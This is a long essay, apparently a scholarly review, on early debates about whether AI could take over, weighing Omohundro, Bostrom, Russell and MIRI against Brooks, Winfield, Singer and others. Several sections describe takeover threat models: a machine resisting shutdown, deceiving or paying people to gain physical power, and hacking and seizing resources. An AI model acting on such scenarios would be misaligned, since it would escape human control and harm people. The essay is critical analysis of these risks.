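Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, was more cautious. He held that certain subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He also thought that survival would mean something different for software, which can move between bodies and copy itself exactly. Such a program might have little reason to protect any particular machine as long as something with the same goal continued to exist, and unplugging one computer might not stop it.

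He listed several limits to the argument. For example, the final goal has to concern the future, and rival machines could change what it makes sense to do. But a modest goal wouldn't reliably keep a machine from gathering resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the machine had no better use for the time and resources, it would never have a reason to stop.

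The drives have remained controversial. Omohundro (2016), in *The basic AI drives in one sentence*, complained of hundreds of vitriolic forum posts about them. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a blog at Utrecht University, argued more carefully in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) that a program's goals mean nothing outside the search space its programmers gave it. A chess program compares only moves on a board, which do not include pulling out a plug. This is correct about ordinary chess programs and shows that Omohundro chose his example badly, but his argument applies only to systems that can model how their actions affect the wider world, including themselves. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, acknowledged that no self-improving systems of the kind he had in mind existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

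### Russell's uncounted variables

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, explained the danger without relying on self-improvement. He was replying on Edge to several people, including Brooks, who had just published his essay calling AI a tool and not a threat. Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on the objective the designers wrote down, and they may have left something out.

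In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Those variables may include something people care about.

In an invented example with two variables, a controller divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town that needs 30. Its designers score it only on the factory's output, which is ten times the square root of the water the factory receives.

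| Water to the factory | Water to the town | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 83.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100.0 |

The last unit of water adds only half a point to the score if it goes to the factory, but it adds nothing if it goes to the town, so the factory gets all the water. The controller has no goal concerning the town, and its only "body" is a set of valves.

Suppose the designers notice the problem and add half a point for each unit the town receives, up to the 30 it needs. The 70–30 split now scores 98.7, which is still less than 100, so the town still gets nothing. At one point per unit, the same split scores 113.7 and becomes the best choice. The designers therefore have to include everything that matters and also weight it correctly. Requiring the controller to send the town 30 units could fail too, because unless the designers specify clean water, the controller could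 run all 100 units through the factory first and send the town 30 units of wastewater.

Russell was right to write "often", because pursuing an objective harms what people care about only when the two compete for something scarce. If the factory couldn't use more than 60 units, the controller would gain nothing by taking the town's share. Omohundro's argument suggests that such competition would be common, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computing power. Russell later made a similar point about survival in Scientific American. He wrote that a robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

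### How software could gain physical power

The water controller can do harm only through its valves. The safety writers thought that a much more capable machine would find other ways to act. Yudkowsky argued that humans started without impressive claws, teeth or armour and got guns and money through their intelligence. He thought people underestimate what such a machine could do because they associate "intelligence" with a brilliant professor, who would be helpless against a gun. Charm and political skill are also abilities of the brain, so he saw no reason to assume that a superintelligent machine would be bad at persuading people.

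The comparison is useful, though it makes software's position look stronger than it is. Early humans had no armour, but they had hands, and even so they took a very long time to get from stone tools to tanks. Yudkowsky needed to explain how a program could begin without hands. Later in the chapter, he imagined a machine with only an internet connection that paid or deceived people into doing its first physical work, until it had manufacturing equipment of its own.

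In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro wrote that such agents would be motivated to obtain other people's resources through trade, manipulation, theft or force. Trade may be the most important of these, because a program that earns money legally can hire people who suspect nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named six abilities that would give a machine great power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. A program could do most of this over a network, although inventing technology usually also requires a laboratory.

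There was already some evidence of what software could do through connected machines. At Stanford in 2007, Omohundro described the Storm worm, malicious software that had infected between one million and 100 million computers. When researchers probed the infected machines, the worm knocked the researchers' own computers off the internet. MIRI cited the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. These cases show that software could take over hardware and control large sums of money without having any intentions. But neither shows that a program could turn such access into lasting control, because criminals had written the worm for their own purposes and Knight's program lost its owner's money without gaining any power.

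To go further, the safety writers relied on new manufacturing technology. Omohundro treated hardware design as one more task for a self-improving system, which might connect ordinary office computers or arrange individual atoms. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to develop molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. One successful spacecraft could start a chain of copies, so reaching distant stars would take few resources beyond those needed for the first launch. The result would be "a sphere of expanding infrastructure" growing at some fraction of the speed of light.

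In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for this kind of outcome, in which a machine turns much of the reachable universe into infrastructure for its goal and destroys humanity's future in the process. In one of his examples, a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, converts the Solar System into computers to help with the calculation, killing people as a side effect. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's line that the machine neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

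In this scenario, the machine builds too much infrastructure. The political scientist P. W. Singer, who listed conditions for a robot takeover, saw the opposite problem, which was that machines would still need people to fuel and repair them.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought all this attention to the program was a mistake. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that started the Edge discussion, Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap 3-D printed drones that kill people, sent out either by terrorists or by an AI that had taken over the printers. Because the deaths would be the same in both cases, he concluded that society should worry about the actuator, the part that acts physically on the world, and find ways to keep killer drones from spreading.

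Lanier's advice to restrict drones is sensible, since it would help whether terrorists or an AI controlled them. But he compared terrorists and an AI that had the same weapon. The safety writers expected a better planner to find more actuators, including people willing to work for money, so controlling one kind of device might not be enough. Lanier also replied, correctly, that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run such an attack, but Bostrom was writing about machines that did not exist yet.

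### Fast self-improvement and speculative nanotechnology

Critics had most reason to doubt the speed of self-improvement. Speed matters a great deal because people could correct a slowly improving machine as its faults appeared, whereas a very fast one might be far ahead of them before they reacted. Good's argument doesn't include a rate. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, after fifty improvements they are about 117 times as good as at the start. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than at the start.

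Trends in the wider economy didn't settle this. When Norvig pointed to steady growth in world output at a 2007 conference, Kurzweil replied that his claims were mainly about information technology and that output figures miss improvements in quality. Computer prices reported by Bailey support Kurzweil's reply. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, about twice the price of a much better iMac thirty years later, even before adjusting for inflation. But people designed both computers, so their prices are weak evidence of how quickly a machine could improve itself. Yudkowsky told the same conference that an intelligence explosion did not depend on accelerating progress in general.

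Yudkowsky, like Kuipers, imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one. That speed would help enormously with programming but much less with chemical experiments or building a factory, which take time however fast the designer thinks. Lanier objected that nobody knew how far away the goal was, so nobody could predict when it would be reached, even if progress really was accelerating.

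The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in a long exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected progress to come from many groups that copied and traded with one another, so no single project would get very far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that a machine rewriting its own design would be a new kind of feedback, for which economic history was a poor guide. J. Storrs Hall told the 2007 conference that, as Hanson had pointed out to him, people already live with superhuman psychopaths in the form of corporations, and "we're not all dead". The strength of that comparison depends partly on whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, because corporations have rivals, auditors and human staff, and a machine in that position might have none of these.

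In 2015 MIRI defended Bostrom's expectation of rapid progress by arguing that computers work faster and more cheaply than human programmers. It thought a program able to improve its own planning and science could far outpace people before the gains began to shrink. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, although it was a prediction about machines nobody had built.

Nanotechnology was just as speculative. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had argued in the early 2000s that the general-purpose molecular assemblers described by enthusiasts could not work. Bostrom allowed for this by writing that a machine might use nanotechnology "or some alternative", and he acknowledged that agents that cannot gather resources easily may often find it not worth the effort. His general argument therefore still holds if molecular assemblers are impossible, but a sudden takeover becomes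 harder to explain. A machine that used ordinary factories and power stations would need people to keep them running, and those people would have time to notice what it was doing and stop working.

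## The argument from embodiment and volition

The early safety writers thought that a program could become dangerous without a body. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, spent the 1980s building small robots and arguing that intelligence starts with sensing and moving. In November 2014 he drew on that experience to tell people to stop worrying about malevolent AI. His essay, available on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), combines a claim about bodies with a much weaker claim about volition, meaning wants or intentions of one's own.

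### Robots that looked instead of remembering

When Brooks started, most AI researchers treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. A vision program would describe a scene in symbols, a reasoning program would plan what to do, and the motors would carry out the plan. Brooks (1990) objected in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that no single description suits every task. In a classic test problem, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and which objects are above others. The program can use this description to plan a climb, but not to decide whether the bananas are rotten.

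Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Robots built this way needed very little internal description of their surroundings because, he wrote, "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot can check it instead of relying on a stored copy.

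In practice, he stacked simple reflexes in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. His first robot, Allen, had three layers:

- The lowest kept it from hitting things. Every sonar echo counted as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined push.
- The middle layer made it wander, by choosing a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
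- The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, correcting the course whenever the lower layers had pushed the robot aside.

The upper layers could override the lower ones, but the reflexes underneath kept running. A later robot, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. The part of Herbert that found a can sent no signal to the arm. The arm started searching when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the arm still carried it off.

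Other researchers were slow to accept this. Brooks recalls that both reviewers of his first paper on layered control advised against publishing it, but that the editor, George Bekey, published it anyway. The title of the 1990 paper was his answer to people who kept telling him what his robots couldn't do. He wrote that elephants don't play chess either, but that this doesn't mean they lack intelligence worth studying.

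He acknowledged that neither his approach nor the older one was close to human-level intelligence, and that both relied on hope for extending their early successes. Herbert is good evidence that a robot can cope with a cluttered office without a detailed internal model, but poor evidence about what a machine would need to run a company or plan a war.

Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easier for machines than perceiving and moving, grew out of similar experience. By 1965, programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. A few years later, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected such programs to cameras and mechanical arms, but the best took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec judged that they often did much worse than a six-month-old child.

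Brooks explained the paradox through evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could skip the early stages, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

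The paradox offers limited reassurance, because if reasoning is the easy part for machines, a program might plan, write software and trade shares long before a robot can clear a table. Those were the abilities that worried the safety writers. Brooks needed a further reason to think that a program without a body would reason badly about the real world.

### Connecting words to things

He found that reason in the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a program get their meaning. A program can store the word "cat" and thousands of true sentences about cats without being able to connect any of them to an actual cat.

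In 2014 Brooks described two attempts to give AI systems common sense by collecting facts. Doug Lenat's team had spent decades on Cyc, writing millions of logical sentences to capture the common sense that people pick up in childhood. Pushpinder Singh at MIT set up a website called Open Mind Common Sense, where ordinary people could type in simple statements about the world. Researchers found both collections useful, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from them. Brooks also wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a robot to something like Watson, IBM's question-answering system. The technical difficulties were enormous, and there was little demand.

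These failures are decent evidence that typing in facts doesn't work, but they don't show that a body is the only remedy, because a program could also learn from recordings, other people's sensors or a simulation. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Kurzweil (2002) made this objection to Brooks's book of that year. Brooks had complained that Kurzweil's forecasts neglected the body's role in human intelligence. Kurzweil replied that a roboticist should appreciate how feasible it was to give a machine a body, and that a virtual body in a virtual environment might do as well.

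Brooks also suggested in the book that living things depend on some principle that scientists had not yet discovered, which he called "the juice". By 2014 he was questioning whether brains compute at all. Turing had modelled computation on people doing sums by following rules, and other pioneers had borrowed from what was known about neurons. Brooks thought that people had since reversed the comparison and begun to treat the brain as a computer. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce all of a worm's behaviour before he would take talk of simulating a human brain seriously. If he was right, Moravec's calculation from the retina measured the wrong thing. But a machine could become dangerous without working like a brain.

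### Machines that want things

Brooks (2000), in *Viewpoint*, asked whether robots might one day demand rights. He reasoned that people are machines made of organic molecules and that people want things, so other machines could in principle want things too. But the robots of the time were far from that point, since they couldn't tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and lacked the dexterity of a one-year-old.

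He was no more dismissive in 2002, when he published *Flesh and Machines*. In an interview with Salon, *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he saw no reason why a machine with a desire to survive and the ability to reproduce should be impossible, but he wondered whether people were clever enough to build one. He pointed out that a raccoon is good with its hands, but nobody expects it to build a robot raccoon.

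The interviewer also asked about the film *Westworld*, in which a robot gunslinger starts killing the guests at an amusement park. Brooks answered that engineers would build robots one after another over decades, keeping the features they liked. If people found that they didn't like "uppity robots", they would build in controls. His answer assumes that faults will show up in weak machines while people can still correct them, and that more capable machines won't find ways around the corrections. Neither assumption is about bodies. Omohundro's chess robot, which has reason to resist being switched off or reprogrammed, is an argument against the second.

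Bodies came up again in 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, ran an issue on the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass people and start improving themselves. In his contribution, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), he restated his view from the 2007 summit that powerful AI would emerge gradually. The condensed text in *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008) includes his remark that his robot insects had taught him the importance of coupling AI to a body. It also lists four abilities that any human-level AI would need:

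- recognising objects as well as a two-year-old
- using language as well as a four-year-old
- handling things as well as a six-year-old
- understanding other people as well as an eight-year-old

Brooks thought that building a machine that could do all this might take ten years or a hundred, and he strongly suspected that human-level AI wouldn't arrive before 2030. But when he discussed whether such machines would take over, he returned to his earlier answer that people would have merged with their technology by then, and didn't mention any of these difficulties.

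So before 2014, embodiment was mainly Brooks's view of how to build an intelligent machine. He didn't fear one because he expected machines to develop gradually and people to merge with them. In that issue of *Spectrum*, Gordon Moore, who had co-founded the chipmaker Intel and spent his career on chips rather than robots, came closest to dismissing the singularity on the grounds that machines lack bodies. Moore pointed out that humans can manipulate their fingers and other parts of their bodies, and he didn't see how machines would close that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people.

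### The essay of November 2014

By late 2014 Brooks was running Rethink Robotics, a company that made factory robots, and famous people outside AI were warning about the technology in the press. "I say, relax," he wrote. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lets machines sort inputs into classes and fit curves to data. It does not give them intent, goals or wants, or an understanding of what they have recognised.
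2. An AI that was malevolent towards people would need an intention to do something, and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour.
3. For its malevolence to succeed, it would also need a direct understanding of the world, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools" with which it could outdo people.
4. Each of these is much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, and will most likely take centuries.
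5. Worrying now about AI that is intentionally evil is therefore a waste of time.

Brooks illustrated the gap with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his previous company. It comes out on a schedule and finds its way around furniture that somebody has moved. When its acoustic sensors pick up dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the rattling dies down. He thought it might have more volition than any other robot. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it doesn't know that houses exist or that people make the dirt.

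Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, repeats whatever task a person has taught it. If it drops a part on the way to a box, it stops. If it bumps into someone, it backs off. But it has no concept of a person that covers both the one in its way and the one who trained it.

These are good examples of how little the robots of 2014 understood, and Brooks knew the machines as well as anyone. MIRI replied in January 2015 that nobody was asking "whether a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world". It thought Brooks had assumed that people were frightened because they overestimated existing AI. Bostrom was writing about machines that did not exist, and his institute at Oxford studied technologies over centuries, so he would still have been interested in these machines if he had learned they were fifty years away.

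In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argued that people misjudge the future of AI because, when they see a machine perform one task well, they credit it with the general competence a person would need for that task. A program might correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. It would also be no help to a robot that had to find the baby and feed it.

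This is a sound warning against extrapolating from a single impressive demonstration. But in the same essay Brooks admitted that image labelling had improved far more in five years than AI practitioners would have predicted. He also recalled that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the thirty-year-old learning method on which deep learning is based, had no future. Those researchers had known backpropagation's weaknesses in detail, much as Brooks knew those of deep learning.

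### Whether a dangerous machine needs a will

MIRI's most important objection was that AI could be dangerous without malice. It cited Russell's point that the danger comes from effective decisions in pursuit of a badly specified objective. Brooks had written about AI that would be "intentionally evil to us". The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, had argued explicitly that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and so cannot set out to destroy anyone.

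MIRI also compared AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at seizing limited resources. In another comparison, a person is trapped on a giant chessboard where the chess computer Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush them. The person's safety depends on which moves Deep Blue tends to make and how good it is at finding them, whether or not it is conscious of playing chess.

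Brooks's description of the Roomba supports MIRI here. He credited it with volition even though it doesn't know that people exist. Volition in that sense is just selecting actions that lead to some result, such as a clean floor, and engineers had been building it into machines for decades. Brooks was therefore wrong to treat volition as a distant achievement, unless he meant conscious wanting, which a machine could lack and still be dangerous.

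Readers on LessWrong, a forum where safety writers often posted, noticed the same omission. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter wrote that Brooks had not directly addressed machines that simply don't care about humans, although some of his arguments could apply to them. But another commenter agreed with most of the essay and thought safety research was probably mostly premature.

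MIRI conceded that a machine might need consciousness to plan as well as a person, because scientists didn't understand consciousness well enough to rule this out. If a machine did need it, Brooks would be right that machines couldn't be dangerous until they were sentient. This requirement would delay the danger without making a sentient machine any safer.

### Hands "and/or other tools"

The rest of Brooks's argument is a list of abilities that a machine would need to win. This part was stronger, and MIRI had much less to say about it. The comparison with an invasive species even weakens MIRI's case, because such a species arrives with a body that can already feed itself and reproduce.

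Brooks was right that a machine would need a good grasp of human behaviour to take over. It would need this to be effective, though Brooks presented it as a requirement for being evil. A machine with no concept of a person can't hate people, but it also can't deceive them or predict what they will do, which is largely why the Roomba is harmless.

Brooks's requirement that a machine have hands "and/or other tools" is harder to defend, and much depends on what counts as a tool. If a bank account, a stolen password or a hired worker counts, a program could have tools without any robotics. If only physical equipment under the machine's direct control counts, the requirement is much stricter, and Brooks gave no reason why a machine couldn't use people's hands instead. Many humans have gained great power without being especially dexterous. Whether a machine could still rely on people for repairs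 and electricity once they opposed it is a separate question.

Embodiment matters most for direct understanding of the world. MIRI agreed that a machine would have to learn the rules of many different environments to rearrange physical things as Deep Blue rearranges chess pieces. Brooks thought this knowledge came from sensing and acting. MIRI thought some physical system other than a brain should be able to model its surroundings, but did not say how it would learn to. In 2014 there wasn't enough evidence to decide how far a program could get without a body of its own. The answer would affect how long human-level AI took to arrive, so Brooks's case for relaxing depends heavily on his timetable.

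### How far away is far away?

As an engineering reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI, Brooks cited an aircraft that could land on a branch, which had required researchers to work out the mathematics of stalling. MIRI called this "an entirely correct point" but didn't accept that human-level AI must therefore be centuries away. In 1850, someone who knew the record of failed flying machines could reasonably have doubted that anyone would fly within sixty years, but would have had no good grounds for confidence that flight was centuries off. To tell whether an invention is 50 or 500 years away, a forecaster needs a good theory of how it will work, and nobody had one for human-level AI.

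The study Brooks cited on past forecasts made his position harder to defend. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the year the forecaster named or the midpoint of a range. These predictions were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the rest.

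Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far more uncertain about any predicted date. Brooks read the study as showing that "no one knows, they just guess", then immediately said that, with spectacular luck, an AI with the intentionality of a lizard might exist within thirty years. Sotala objected to that confidence in his reply.

The study also contained a mistake that neither Brooks nor MIRI could have known about at the time. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, so the same person could appear on both sides of the comparison. Brooks did, and so did Moravec, Kurzweil and Good. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding about experts was based on an error, and Armstrong worked out new figures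 using four groups:

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but they give Brooks some support, since ordinary AI researchers were about half as likely as the general AI researchers to expect success within 10 to 25 years. They don't support an estimate of "centuries", because fewer than a quarter of the predictions by ordinary AI researchers were for more than 75 years away, and only seven of the full set of 95 gave a date after 2100. Sotala's objection still holds after the correction, because it depended on how widely the forecasts were spread, not on who made them.

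Brooks's earlier statements also fit poorly with his timetable. In 2008 he had allowed that a machine with a child's dexterity and social understanding might take only ten years. The dates in his 1990 paper also put the first reptiles about nine-tenths of the way through the history of life. Brooks then treated that history as a guide to difficulty, which implies that an AI on the level of a lizard would be most of the way to a human-level one. This is not a forecast, since engineers needn't take as long as evolution did over any stage, but it weakens the lizard comparison as a reassurance.

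Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting work that needs only effort and money, such as finishing a video game, but bad at predicting insights, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks's argument about the branch was that AI needed insights. If he was right, forecasts based on faster computers were unreliable, and so was his own forecast.

MIRI argued for starting safety work early, quoting the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who had observed that security research on a new technology usually lags behind research on making it work. Security adds cost but no new abilities, so people tend to leave it until later. Brooks could fairly have answered that work done centuries early would probably address the wrong kind of machine.

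### Winfield's chain of ifs

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, told people not to worry three months before Brooks did. In his *Guardian* article *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, Winfield (2014) rejected the fear that ever cleverer machines would overwhelm humanity. He did want some caution, and Robohub summarized the article as saying that people need to be careful but can keep control.

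He argued that a disaster of this kind requires several things to happen, and that the failure of any one of them would prevent it. As an illustration, suppose there are five steps: someone builds a human-level AI, the AI learns how to improve itself, it becomes far more capable than people, it starts to take resources that people need, and nobody manages to stop it. Multiplying the chances of the five steps gives the chance that all five happen.

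| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, or even thinks each step fairly likely, should therefore consider the disaster unlikely. This reasoning is a useful corrective to a vivid story, in which each event seems to lead naturally to the next.

However, the answer is very sensitive to the probabilities, which are easy to choose badly. Each one has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. People may seem quite likely to stop a dangerous machine if it is an ordinary program, but their chances are worse if it is already far more capable than they are. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting the same story into ten steps and giving each one a probability of 80% lowers the total to 11%.

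The chain also describes a single attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone learns to build human-level AI, and that ten separate projects then each have a 50% chance of completing each of the other four steps. The chance that at least one of them completes the chain is about 24%, compared with 3% for a single project. Even 3% would be a high chance of permanently losing control of the future.

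Winfield seems to have thought that worrying about AI takeover would draw scarce attention away from real dangers. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, September 2014), he accused worriers of treating one unlikely possibility as though it deserved special study. He asked readers to imagine that someone had invented faster-than-light travel and to dwell on all the ways people could misuse it. He argued that they would soon want to ban the research and would forget about climate change, a real danger.

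Winfield was right that imagining a disaster in detail makes it feel more likely. But faster-than-light travel conflicts with well-tested physics, while human-level intelligence already exists in humans. Brooks had called human beings an "existence proof" in 1990, and he thought a machine could in principle do whatever they do. Winfield's comparison with climate change and bioterrorism is stronger, since money and researchers devoted to one danger are not available for another. None of this depends on robots or bodies, so a programmer who had never worked with a robot could have argued the same way.

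## The argument from physical infrastructure

Brooks wrote that a malevolent machine would need dexterous hands to outdo people, but he didn't discuss what would happen after it had won. Power stations need fuel and machines wear out. If people do all the refuelling and repairs, a victorious machine that lost their help would soon stop working. The physical infrastructure objection builds on this dependence:

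1. To take over, machines have to act on the physical world.
2. To stay in control, they have to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help. Otherwise people could defeat them by refusing to work.
3. Robots can't do this.
4. So machines can't take over until robots can.

Writers who made this objection before 2015 discussed petrol, broken parts and doorknobs. They had no standard name for the objection and didn't describe it as being about infrastructure. They had plenty of evidence that robots couldn't look after themselves, but much less reason to think that holding power requires self-sufficiency.

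### Singer's four conditions

The clearest version came from P. W. Singer, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Singer had spent four years on *Wired for War* (2009), a book about military robots, when the magazine Slate asked him whether the robot revolt in the *Terminator* films could come true. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, set four conditions for a machine takeover:

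- The machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power. Armies wanted the opposite, because they bought robots to take risks in place of soldiers.
- They would need to be more intelligent than people but have no good human qualities, such as empathy. Singer's Roomba couldn't reason its way out from under his sofa.
- There would have to be "independent robots that could fuel, repair, and reproduce themselves without human help".
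- People would have to lose every means of overriding the machines or shaping their decisions.

Singer thought existing robots were far from self-sufficient. His example was the Global Hawk, a spy drone that could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, hunt for a terrorist for 24 hours, fly home and land. People still had to refuel it, repair it and update its instructions.

Another drone, the Predator, had an average of 68 people working with it, according to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*. Most of them analysed the data it collected, which better software might do, so the number exaggerates how much the drone depended on manual work by people. The Air Force was also trying to refuel drones from tanker aircraft without human control. A drone had to hold its position beside the tanker for nearly half an hour, even in turbulence. Engineers had tested this mainly in simulation, and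 a Learjet took the drone's place on practice flights.

Singer's conditions varied slightly between interviews. In Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen*, he left out superior intelligence and added that the robots would have to take people by surprise. He expected people to push back as machines gradually became more intelligent, but admitted that the last stages might go by too fast for anyone to see. He also thought people who had grown up with *Terminator* would surely fit an off switch. But the army wouldn't want a switch an enemy could reach, and some weapons already acted too quickly for humans to have much control. A soldier could override C-RAM, a gun system that shot down incoming rockets, but might have only half a second to do it.

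In Popular Science's *Robots at War* (2009), Singer said he was a social scientist, not an engineer. He had interviewed generals, drone pilots, heads of robotics companies, and roboticists who refused to work for the military. In *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors* (2009), he explained that one chapter of his book covers what scientists and soldiers thought of a robot revolt.

Most of the roboticists' views that reached the press rested on other reasons. Brooks again argued that people would merge with their technology, according to the Daily Herald's *Scientists debate possibility of a robot war*. Robert Finkelstein, a pioneer of military robots, took the risk seriously and thought the technology might end either humanity or war. Many roboticists joked that just as the robots were about to take over, their Microsoft software would crash. The joke comes closest to the infrastructure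 objection because it is about reliability. But Singer, the political scientist who stated the condition about self-sufficiency, didn't credit it to any roboticist in his article and interviews, though one may have suggested it to him.

### Stuck robots and slow experiments

Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, had more experience with robots, having worked on them at NASA in his first job after college. His *Robot Apocalypse* answered a reader who asked how long humanity would last if the robots revolted. Boing Boing recommended the piece in August 2012 in *Howto survive a robot uprising*.

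Munroe supposed that every existing machine turned on people overnight, with no improvement in technology. Most laboratory robots would fall over while charging at the door, and the few that got out would attack a paper towel dispenser. The biggest robots, those in factories, were bolted to the floor, so people could leave. The roughly ten million cars on American roads at any moment would kill some of their occupants, but parked cars would have no way of finding anyone. Armed drones would be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles, but the rest of the fleet would be unable to get out of their hangars.

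Munroe, who had built robots and concluded that they "never, ever work right", made the infrastructure objection as a joke. But he ruled out new technology, and so avoided the question that interested the safety writers.

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly accepted that an AI more intelligent than people might appear before 2045, but predicted that very little would happen the next day. He was arguing against a scenario in which, within hours, a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out how to design artificial proteins. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better ones.

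Kelly called the assumption behind this "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the existing papers and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist. Someone has to run the experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations could help, but people would have to test them against the real thing, which also takes time.

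His argument was about the pace of discovery, and he didn't discuss takeover. It still bears on how quickly a machine could build its own infrastructure. It gives good reason to doubt that two days would be enough, but no reason to think an AI couldn't get the experiments done over several years. In the scenario he quoted, the AI also uses other people's laboratories and a delivery service, and he didn't object to that part.

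### How often robots broke down

Field studies gave the objection its best support. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed thirteen robots of seven models for two years and recorded every failure. On average, a robot ran for 8 hours before failing and was available for use less than half the time. Among robots used in the field, the vehicle itself caused 42% of the failures and the control system 29%.

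The results improved when the researchers added a third year of data and two more robots. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported an average of 24 hours between failures and an availability of 54%. The researchers warned that the time between failures and the repair time varied too widely for the averages to predict much.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), the most wide-ranging of these studies, combined ten sets of records on military and rescue robots, including some from the search of the World Trade Center ruins in 2001. The average time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours, and one trial had 35 failures in 32 days. Some failures were mechanical, but others came from unstable control software or from radio links too weak to carry video, which a machine that needed no human operator might not need.

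In her master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), Carlson found that in two of the earlier studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. In another set of records, however, 94% of the failures stopped the robot from working until someone repaired it.

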